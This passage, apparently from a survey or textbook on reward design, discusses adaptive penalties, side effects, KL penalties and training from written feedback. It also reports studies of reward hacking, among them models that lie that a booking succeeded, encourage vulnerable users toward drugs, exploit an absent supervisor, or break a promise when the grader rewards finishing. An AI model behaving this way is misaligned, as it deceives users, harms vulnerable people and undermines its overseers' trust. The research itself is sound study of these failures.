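The alternative is to set a limit on damage and let the limit determine the weight. In constrained optimisation, λ is then a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of damage at which the agent just stays within the limit. With a fixed weight below 5, the delivery robot from the section on expressing goals drives fast every day, and with one above 5 it parks every day. Suppose instead that the weight starts at 4.95 and changes each day by 0.1 × (damage − 1). The robot drives fast on the first day, causing 2 units of damage, which raises the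 weight to 5.05. The next day it parks, causing none, which lowers the weight back to 4.95. It keeps alternating because the weight depends on past damage, so damage averages exactly 1 unit a day, the owner's limit.

The method in Osei's 2026 cleaning experiment is closer to a fixed penalty, although Osei calls it constrained. The robot, which had learned to hide dirt under rugs, now received a penalty of 1 each time it covered dirt and another 1 if it was still holding dirt when the episode ended. The weight on these penalties stayed at 2. In the final test, the retrained robot used no rugs and delivered 2 of the 4 units of dirt, up from none before retraining. The training data had changed too, with half of each batch coming from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and performance fell back towards that of the original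 robot.

Osei also proves that, in this world,

rise in sensor score = dirt delivered + total cost.

For the retrained robot, this is 3 = 2 + 1. Since it covered nothing, the cost of 1 means that it ended the episode holding a unit of dirt, although Osei writes that it no longer abandoned any. (The figures for the original robot do not quite fit together. Osei gives a rise of 2, but the sensor starts at 20 and its final score was 23.)

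The equation also means that subtracting the cost, with a weight of 1, from the sensor score gives the true reward. Osei could write such a cost because the world allows only two ways to cheat and both were known, but a designer who knows every way to cheat can already write down the true reward.

A hard limit would block the robot's cheating once the penalty reached a number K. The dirt delivered would then be at least the rise in the sensor score minus K in every episode, not just on average. Osei derived this guarantee but did not test it. It also holds for a robot that stands still, because its sensor score doesn't rise and it delivers no dirt.

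Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tested an adjustable weight on language models. Their method doesn't train the model but filters its choices. A main model rates how useful each available action is, and several weaker models, the overseers, score the same actions. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a cautious baseline action. After each step, the weight changes as follows:

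new λ = λ + η × (violation − target)

With η = 0.1 and a target of 10%, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays steady on average when one step in ten is a violation.

One test used a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Over ten runs of 100 steps, the averages were:

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
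|---|---|---|
| Always the action with fewest violations | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The method kept violations near the target, and the loosest target did not reduce the reward. In a second test, on software repairs, the main model's most thorough solution contained a deliberate security flaw about half the time. With a target of 5%, the method let flawed code through in 5.0% of cases, but the share of problems solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%.

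In the game, separate calls to the main model counted the violations, and those counts determined both the baseline action and the changes in λ. A designer who has such counts could subtract them directly from the reward. The experiment shows that an adjustable weight can hold a known kind of violation to a chosen rate. It doesn't show that the penalty can detect harms nobody thought to count. Overman and Bayati add that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

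### Side effects of language-model agents

Without a penalty, language models often cause side effects, even though they already know a lot about vases. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models the box puzzle as text, without explaining the goal or the reward. The models' scores on the hidden measure, which includes the damage, were 6 to 10 points below their visible rewards. Pushing the box into the corner lowers the hidden score by 10 points, so the models probably did this in most episodes.

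Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, let two models play the same puzzle repeatedly and write rules for themselves between rounds. When they saw only their visible reward, they typically took the short route, which scores 45 on the visible reward and 35 on the hidden measure. When they also received an unexplained warning after each dangerous step, they typically found the detour, which scores 43 on both. One model worked out that the danger depended on the direction of the push. Because the warnings came from the hidden measure itself, the result shows that the models had lacked information rather than ability. When 10% or more of the safe steps also triggered a warning, the model tested fell back to a hidden score of 35.

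*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on a more realistic set of 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of permitted changes, and a program counts any other change as a side effect. Models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests caused the most side effects. For example, when asked to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, models often picked one of two matching emails, although they had instructions to ask. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs had a side effect. Listing permitted changes avoids having to list every possible side effect, but someone has to write the list for each task, and the test measures whether changes were permitted rather than whether they were harmful. The study did not train models to avoid these changes.

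In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a model with penalties, using a hand-written list of forbidden actions. A program checks each action and subtracts reward for forbidden ones, such as deleting a database. The training method compares several attempts at the same task, so if the only reward is for success and every attempt fails, the model has nothing to learn from. With penalties, it can still learn to avoid forbidden actions, because failed attempts that include them score lower than those that don't.

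On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 0.66 violations per episode with the penalties and 3.71 without. Its success rate was similarly low in both cases (10% and 12%), so this result is weak evidence of how much the penalties would reduce a capable agent's success rate. On simpler administration and customer-service tasks, penalised models kept a high success rate with almost no violations. The full method also rewards the correct alternative to each forbidden action and starts from demonstrations, and it was unreliable without these additions. With a penalty and no reward for success, every run ended with a model that completed no tasks, because the easiest way to avoid violations is to do nothing.

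Amodei and colleagues were right that a list of side effects to penalise can never be complete, but Li and Shi's results suggest that a partial list is useful when a program can reliably recognise the worst actions. General measures of side effects cover more kinds of damage, but the evidence for them comes mainly from small grids and one game.

### The KL penalty

Developers of language models often use another penalty that looks similar but measures something different. They keep a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and subtract the following from the reward for giving answer y to prompt x:

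β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives this answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model does. The average of the logarithm over answers from the model being trained is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which gives the penalty its name.

If training doubles an answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.69, whether the answer is an apology or a command that wipes a disk. A harmful answer incurs no penalty if the reference model gives it equally often, while an excellent answer is penalized heavily if the reference model rarely gives it. In the terms used for side effects, the reference model is the baseline, and the deviation is in the trained model's choice of words, not in their effects on the world.

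The penalty is useful for a different reason. A reward model is usually most accurate on text like the examples it learned from, and the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to such text. The best policy under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × e^(reward/β)

which has the same form as the limited optimisation that Marklund and colleagues study, with 1/β as the optimisation pressure. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and the second scores 1 point higher only because of an error in the reward model. With β = 1, the trained model gives the second answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so more than 99.99% of the time. The penalty therefore limits how far the model exploits the error but doesn't correct it. To protect files on a disk, a designer needs a term that depends on what happens to the files, such as Li and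 Shi's penalty for destructive commands.

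## Experiments with deliberately flawed rewards

A KL penalty limits how far a model exploits an error in its reward, but a designer also needs to know how much harm the error does. Measuring that harm requires the true reward, which researchers in the experiments below usually know because they wrote it themselves. They train an agent on a proxy and then score its behaviour with the true reward. Nearly every simplified proxy is hackable under the formal definition of Skalse and colleagues, so the experiments are mainly useful for showing how large the loss is and when it appears.

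### Stronger agents and worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: driving cars through traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They distinguish three kinds of error:

- *Misweighting.* The proxy includes the right considerations but gives one of them the wrong weight, for example by penalising lane changes too little.
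- *Ontological error.* The proxy measures the same idea in a different way, for example by average speed instead of average journey time.
- *Wrong scope.* The proxy covers only part of what matters, such as the speed of cars near a junction.

They trained neural networks of very different sizes on these proxies. Larger networks earned less true reward on five of the nine: one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four with ontological errors, and the only one with the wrong scope.

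In one traffic task, a car controlled by the network has to merge onto a motorway, and the proxy is average speed. Small networks merged, but large ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. Suppose ten cars on the motorway and one on the ramp each have a kilometre to go. If the car merges, all eleven drive at 20 metres per second and arrive in 50 seconds. If it waits for ten minutes, the others drive at 25 metres per second. The average speed during the wait rises to 22.7 metres per second, but the average journey takes about 95 seconds. This happens because a stopped car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, while its journey time keeps growing.

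For four of the five harmful proxies, the agent switched to a different strategy at a certain network size, and the proxy reward jumped while the true reward suddenly dropped. Tests on smaller networks would have given little warning. Checking that the proxy usually agrees with the true reward wouldn't have helped much either, because Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two in most of the cases where the agent exploited the proxy.

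Larger networks caused problems elsewhere but not in Riverraid. There, longer training on a proxy that under-penalised jerky movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

Some of these failures are debatable, because the researchers chose the true rewards, and many people would prefer the policies that scored poorly on two of them. In the epidemic task, large networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the political cost of acting before the public sees a threat. In the diabetes task, large networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin, which counts as a failure because the true reward was the patient's expected bill.

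### Language models in the gridworlds

The box puzzle is one of nine small worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Five of the nine have a hidden measure that differs from the visible reward. Çağatan and Zhao tested language models on all nine worlds, then trained smaller models on four.

In the Boat Race world, the agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden measure tracks its progress around the course. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off one arrow tile and scored 12.7 on the hidden measure. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps and scored 48.4. The prompt didn't mention laps, which explains part of the failure. When told to complete laps, a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0.

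A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. In a world that tests whether agents avoid an off switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning on four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, rewarding them only with the visible reward. In the Absent Supervisor world, a shortcut costs the agent reward only when a supervisor is present, although the designer wants the agent to avoid it always. The largest model's scores changed as follows (its training in these two worlds stopped before it had fully converged):

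| World | Visible, before | Visible, after | Hidden, before | Hidden, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | −62.5 | about 40 | −62.5 | about 25 |
| Boat Race | −35.2 | about 22 | −28.7 | about 0 |

They conclude that training failed to improve hidden performance. Their own figures show that it did improve, but by less than the visible reward.

The researchers blame poor exploration, saying the models quickly find a decent strategy and never try another. They tried giving finer credit for individual steps, encouraging exploration in the prompt, showing the models more of their past moves, and adding a bonus for randomness. None of these closed the gap, and a larger randomness bonus made the models incoherent.

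The scores suggest a simpler explanation. In Boat Race, the trained models earned about 22 in visible reward from looping and Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24 by driving laps, so an agent that discovered laps would have had little reason to switch to them. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more when the supervisor is absent. Both environments have the wrong reward, like the grid with the +20 pit, and more exploration can't fix that.

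Training worked better where the visible reward was also the true one. In Distributional Shift, which changes the layout between training and testing, models of every size learned to reach the goal. But in Island Navigation, most models learned to walk into the water, because drowning ends the episode and stops the loss of 1 point per step. Reaching the goal earns far more, so these models had failed to learn to maximize their reward, like the agent in the +5 pit. One run of the largest model found the goal.

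### Features that merely accompany success

A reward model that learns from human judgments can develop flaws that nobody planted. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) started with a known true reward for three simulated robot tasks. They used it to label 52,326 pairs of attempts at each task, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that model to train a robot.

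| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learning algorithm was not at fault, because the reward models scored these robots higher than the ones trained on the true reward.

In the feeding task, a correct reward is highest when the spoon is at the mouth, but the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved behind it. Nearly all the attempts in the data approached from the front, where the two rewards agree, so the error hardly affected accuracy on new pairs from the same source. A robot trained on the learned reward moved the spoon behind the patient's head.

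In the reaching task, good attempts happened to involve slightly faster movement, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds from the reward model greatly improved the robot's performance. The same change did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs.

The robot did worse when the reward model lacked relevant information. In another version of the feeding task, it succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had data on the food particles and 4% when it didn't. When the reward model lacked this data, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed the information.

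In the scratching task, though, the reward model failed even with all the relevant measurements, more data and a larger network. It improved sharply once the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had just completed a scratch.

Accuracy was also a poor guide when the labels contained errors. Robots trained with some reward models of 99.5% accuracy performed worse than robots trained with others of 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for straying from the reward model's training data, much as a KL penalty does for a language model. The robot did even worse. They attribute this to the extra network that estimated the penalty, which gave the robot something else to exploit.

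### Separating quality from length and style

Reward models for text can make the same kind of mistake. If people's preferred answers tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to prevent this by adding artificial pairs of answers to the training data:

1. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer to a question good, such as accuracy and relevance.
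2. It rewrites an answer so that one of these qualities gets better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
3. The researchers attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie.

Neither answer is any good as a reply to the unrelated question, so the remaining differences are mostly in length, tone and formatting. The tie teaches the reward model to ignore them. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the training loss for a tie is

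−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability of being preferred. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, a model built on Gemma-2-9B and trained with this method picked the better answer 87.8% of the time. Ordinary training gave 81.2%, and RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, gave 82.5%. Most of the gain over RRM came from questions about safety (74.7% to 87.1%) and reasoning (87.3% to 94.4%). In several other configurations, scores on chat questions fell by up to about 3 points. The model also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of edits that leave an answer's meaning unchanged.

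The method is only as good as the language model's list of qualities. Srivastava and colleagues also used the new reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, rather than to train a language model. Choosing among answers exploits the reward model's errors much less than the kind of training that sent the spoon behind the patient's head.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method, CausalRM, changes the network but not the data. It splits the network's internal summary of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and only the causal part determines the reward. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while the rest of the network learns to make it fail. Two further terms in the training objective limit how much information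 each part carries and require the two together to reconstruct the original summary.

To test the method, they planted a flaw in dialogue data by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. If the additions are independent, 68% of pairs have the phrase in only one answer, and in 94% of those it is the preferred one. The test data had the phrase equally often in both. These are the averages on data similar to the training data, including two earlier methods, GoalRM and InfoRM:

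| Reward model | Correct rankings, mathematics | Correct answers after reinforcement learning | Change in dialogue accuracy with planted phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | −11.4 points |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | −8.9 |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | −1.7 |

CausalRM did best in every column. Its scores for mathematical solutions barely changed with length, while the other reward models favoured shorter solutions. InfoRM ranked answers almost as well as the standard reward model, but the language model trained on it was 20 points less accurate, a mismatch also seen in the robot tasks.

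It is less clear why CausalRM works. If length predicts people's choices, the second predictor pushes it out of the non-causal part, and the main objective favors keeping it in the causal part. Nothing in the objective distinguishes a cause of quality from something that reliably accompanies it. The same problem arose with the reformulated drugs, where identical statistics fitted two different causal explanations. Part of the benefit may come from limiting information, because InfoRM also does this, without the split, and the planted phrase reduced its accuracy much less than the standard model's. The artificial pairs of Srivastava and colleagues at least add outside knowledge about causes, even if it comes from another language model.

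### Approval from simulated users

Another weakness of rewarding a model for people's approval is that the model may be able to influence those people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards highly rated replies and away from poorly rated ones.

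In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like chats, users who wanted to take drugs or steal gave good ratings for encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, and similar training had the same effect on Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

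In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and continued to give everyone else sensible advice. The vulnerable users were easy to identify because their profiles described them as gullible, but the result also held without that description. Treating the two groups differently earns the most reward, and average statistics hide the difference. At 2%, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

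The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data improved scores on the standard tests but did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of travelling instead.

This is only a partial test of the theory of changing preferences. The therapy users wanted encouragement from the start, so the model exploited a weakness they already had. The closest match to Bob and the conspiracy theories is a setting where the model's advice affects whether the user tries something harmful, which then affects how they rate the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic. Extending conversations to as many as ten steps did not produce noticeably more harm,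 but training on them was unstable. No real users took part, unlike in OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025.

### Siding with the grader

In all these cases, training taught the agent to exploit a particular flaw. It might also teach a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, and gives an example in which a user asks for an odd number, stray text says that a grader rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

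Reward-seeking is hard to detect. As long as the grader rewards what the designer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the designer's intentions. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. For one copy, the documents said that the grader prefers a feature f and that another authority, such as users or the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

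gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite.

The experiment includes a second authority because, in early trials that described only one authority's preference, models inferred that other authorities wanted the same thing. A change in behaviour therefore did not show whom the model was trying to please.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The model broke its promise at these rates:

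| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same trend appeared in coding style choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the late versions sided with the grader more than the early ones did. Their choices between authorities other than the grader changed much less.

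The method also gave sensible results where the researchers knew what to expect. On short programming tasks, models trained to please one authority had the largest gaps in favour of that authority. In a model trained to cheat on tests, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. The evidence that ordinary training increases reward-seeking is narrower, since it comes from a single training run, mostly on coding tasks. The strength of the trend also varied from test to test.

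*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can cheat out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without representing the grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well whenever good behaviour earns reward. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty. A designer who corrected the reward would therefore see an honest model, but could not rely on it to stay honest when it expected no grader or a different one.

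### Planted flaws and accidental ones

Researchers usually plant flaws they expect an agent to exploit. Williams and colleagues say they chose settings where they expected harmful behaviour, so their results show that training can produce such behaviour, but not how often this happens by accident.

A detector that misses a deliberate flaw, which its designers know about, will probably also miss an accidental one that nobody knows about. Pan and colleagues tested several detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. On at least one task, each detector they reported rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Success on a deliberate flaw is weaker evidence about accidental ones, because a reward model that learns to ignore one planted phrase may still respond to some other irrelevant feature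 that nobody thought to test.

Some of the experiments also produced unplanned flaws. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, and some agents found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on. The error in the feeding robot's reward was also unplanned, since it came from the data. The researchers could recognise it because they had the true reward. On the learned reward alone, the robot that fed patients 60% of the time scored 277, and the one that fed them 99% of the time scored 124.

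## Experiments with feedback richer than a single number

In the experiments with flawed rewards, agents learned bad behaviour because the reward ranked it too highly. When people train language models on checkable tasks, the reward often ranks answers correctly but gives the model little information about how to improve. Since 2025, several groups have therefore trained models on written feedback as well as numbers.

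### One bit per attempt

An attempt at a hard problem can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A pass-or-fail check then returns 1 or 0, which is at most one bit of information, and less if the result is predictable. If the model passes with probability p, the average information per attempt is

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

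A pass-or-fail reward gives an average of 1 bit of information per attempt when the probability of success, p, is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. The essay *bits per sample* multiplies the information per attempt by the number of attempts per unit of computation, and argues that reinforcement learning does badly on both measures. Pretraining, by contrast, computes an error on every token. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) therefore calls the success of reinforcement learning puzzling.

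Part of the answer may be that the model needs few bits. *sft v rl* (2025) cites the researcher John Schulman's estimate that 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supply at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. That is still over 70 times the length of the program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed for school mathematics.

These bits also differ from those in the theorem of Marklund and colleagues, which measure how much information the whole reward function contains about what people want. For example, a large suite of unit tests can describe the intended program in great detail and still return one bit per attempt.

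The one-bit limit applies to pass-or-fail rewards, not to all scalar rewards. The share of ten tests that a program passes can take 11 values, so it can carry up to 3.5 bits. Verma calls binary rewards the source of the most repeated failure in the training runs and recommends making the reward continuous wherever possible. Programs that pass 2, 5 and 8 of the ten tests all get 0 from a pass-or-fail reward, but a continuous reward can give them different scores.

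### Which step deserves the credit

GRPO, the usual baseline in these experiments, makes several attempts at each problem. In its simplest form, it gives each attempt this credit:

credit = reward for the attempt − average reward of the group

If two of eight attempts succeed, every token in the successful ones gets a credit of +0.75 and every token in the others gets −0.25, including any correct steps before the mistake. Working out which step made the difference is called credit assignment. If all eight attempts fail, every token gets zero credit, which happens 92% of the time when the success rate is 1%.

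Different mistakes can also get the same score. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, use the equation 2x + 5 = 13. One solution continues with 2x = 13 + 5, which has a wrong sign, and another jumps straight to x = 3. Both steps might score 0.2, but a critique can explain what is wrong with each. (Critiques can miss things too. The sample critique of the second step mentions only the missing algebra, not that the answer should be 4.)

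*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one answer that is correct but redundant and another that is compact but full of typos. Both might get 0.8. If the designer considers them equally good, 0.8 is the right reward for both and ranks them correctly against everything else, but it leaves out how to fix each one.

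### Learning from a critic

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters using critiques from one with 235 billion:

1. The small model attempts a problem.
2. The large model writes a critique of up to 200 words, ending with whether the attempt was correct.
3. The small model reads the critique and tries again.

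Critiques are not available at test time, so the small model has to learn to do better on its first attempt. Song and colleagues tried two ways to teach it this. In *self-distillation*, the model learns to produce its successful second attempts from the question alone. The credit for a second attempt is its reward minus the average reward of the *first* attempts. If one in four first attempts is correct and all the second attempts are correct, each second attempt gets +0.75. Subtracting the average reward of the second attempts instead would give zero, and the model would learn nothing from the improvement.

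In *feedback modelling*, the model trains on the ordinary reward for both attempts and also learns to predict the critique. Song and colleagues argue that this helps most when successes are rare, since every failed attempt still comes with a critique to learn from. They prove that if a fraction ε of attempts succeed, a learner with only the reward needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to reliably estimate even one component of the direction in which it should change.

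These are the scores on first attempts, without critiques:

| Task | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with critique | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out who is lying | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path through a grid | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Distances in a grid of 0s and 1s | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

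The gains are large on two of the puzzles and modest in mathematics. On the third puzzle, plain GRPO with critiques in the prompt did almost as well as the new methods, although Song and colleagues write that this approach barely improves first attempts.

On the shortest-path puzzle, the baseline model, trained with ordinary GRPO, learned to answer "infeasible" every time. That answer is presumably right often enough to earn some reward, but finding the paths earns much more. The reward was correct, but the model failed to optimise it, like the agent that kept falling into the +5 pit. A critique that pointed out a legal move stopped the model from always answering "infeasible".

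When the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse, so the content of the critiques mattered. But that content sometimes included the solution, as in one published critique that lists every square on a correct path. The small model was therefore partly learning from a much larger, stronger one. None of the baselines trains the small model directly on the large model's solutions, so the experiment can't separate the value of criticism from the value of a better-informed teacher.

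### A model as its own teacher

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid the stronger teacher. Their method, SDPO, works as follows for programming problems:

1. The model writes several programs, and the environment runs them.
2. For each program, the method collects feedback, such as an error message and a successful program from the same group, if there is one.
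3. The same model reads the feedback and recalculates the probability of each token in its original program. It does not write a new one.
4. Each possible next token gets the credit log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback).

In one example, the task is to return all the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n". The probabilities change mainly where the code sets the end of the range. If a token's probability there falls from 0.6 to 0.15, its credit is −1.39, while a token whose probability stays at 0.9 gets zero.

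On 131 recent contest problems, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 48.8% when trained with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated programs.

Hübotter and colleagues also averaged SDPO's credits so that each attempt got one number, as in GRPO. The model did worse than with separate credits but still better than with GRPO. Part of SDPO's gain over GRPO therefore remains when each attempt gets a single number, as long as that number is calculated using the feedback.

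Another test used science questions and tool-use tasks where the environment returned only a score. The only feedback on a failed attempt was a successful attempt at the same question. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, so some of SDPO's advantage comes from making better use of ordinary scalar rewards.

Written feedback matters most before the first success. The researchers kept training the model on nine very hard programming problems, one at a time. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling without training and 35.6% for a long conversation that included the error messages. GRPO could not have learned anything from these problems until an attempt succeeded.

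The method depends on the model understanding its feedback. With a weaker model of 1.5 billion parameters, SDPO did worse than GRPO, and Hübotter and colleagues warn that misleading feedback could also make it fail. In the contest experiments, the tests used in training were a random half of those used for the final score, and the error messages can include the input on which a program failed. Part of SDPO's gain may therefore have come from access to test cases for which GRPO received only a pass or a fail.

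### Conditioning on praise

Luo and colleagues go further and remove the scalar reward from the training objective. In their feedback-conditional policy, the critique becomes part of the prompt:

1. A model with 7 billion parameters answers questions, and GPT-5-nano writes a critique of each answer.
2. The model learns to reproduce each answer, good or bad, given the question and the critique that the answer received.
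3. To get a good answer, the user adds a favourable critique to the question, such as one that calls the reasoning accurate and clear.
4. In a second stage, the model answers under favourable critiques, GPT-5-nano critiques the new answers, and the model trains on these pairs.

If o is an answer, x the question and c the critique, the first stage aims at

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) × P(c | x, o)

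Suppose the original model gives a poor answer 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, and the critic praises the poor one 10% of the time and the good one 80%. Conditioning on praise gives the two answers weights of 0.09 and 0.08, so the good one now appears 47% of the time.

The model learned to follow the critiques. On MATH500, it got 68.5% right after a favourable critique and 17.1% after one describing the answer as incoherent.

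This comparison controls for extra supervision better than the others, because GPT-5-nano supplied both the critiques and the scores for the GRPO baseline. The method's advantage almost disappears here, with an average of 38.7% over five mathematics benchmarks, against 38.4% for GRPO. On general reasoning, it averaged 47.8%, against 47.5% for the best scalar method.

The method is also closer to scalar reward than its title suggests. Luo and colleagues show that, for a favourable critique, the formula above gives the best policy for a scalar reward with a KL penalty. That reward is log P(c | x, o), the logarithm of the model's chance of being praised. They also used scores to decide which critiques counted as favourable, and dropped questions where the answers were all right or all wrong.

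Errors in what the critic praises can therefore do as much damage as errors in a reward. When the critic praised answers for being concise, answers got shorter and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues suspect a loop in which short answers earn this praise and then become examples of how to earn it. They removed critiques about length, as a designer might remove a faulty term from a reward function.

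### Critiques of each step

STRIDE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains the critic as well. A generator writes solutions in numbered steps, and a verifier writes a critique of every step and an overall verdict. Training repeats a cycle of 13 updates:

- In nine updates, the generator trains with GRPO on whether its final answers are correct.
- In three, the verifier trains on whether its overall verdicts are correct. Nobody labels the individual steps.
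- In one, the generator returns to problems where all its attempts failed and the verifier noticed. It restarts from each step up to the first one marked wrong, with the verifier's critiques in the prompt, and again trains on whether the final answer is correct.

STRIDE averaged 51.1% on five mathematics benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter generator, compared with 37.0% for GRPO and 46.1% for TANGO, an earlier method that trains a similar verifier but turns its verdicts on the steps into scores. The averages were much closer with a Llama model, at 36.0% for STRIDE, 32.3% for GRPO and 33.5% for TANGO. Some of the benchmarks are small. The 2024 AIME competition has only 30 problems, so STRIDE's lead over TANGO there (26.7% to 20.0%) is two problems. Giving GRPO as much computing time as STRIDE made almost no difference.

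Zhang and colleagues also separated the effect of the critiques from the effect of restarting. GRPO alone scored 74.6% on MATH500, and the variants scored as follows:

| Where the generator restarts | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the step marked wrong | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| At every step up to that one | 79.1% | 84.6% |

Restarting where the verifier chose, with no critiques in the prompt, accounted for 4.5 points of the 10-point gain. Adding the critiques accounted for the other 5.5. Restarts without critiques did worse than TANGO, which uses scores for each step and reached 81.4%.

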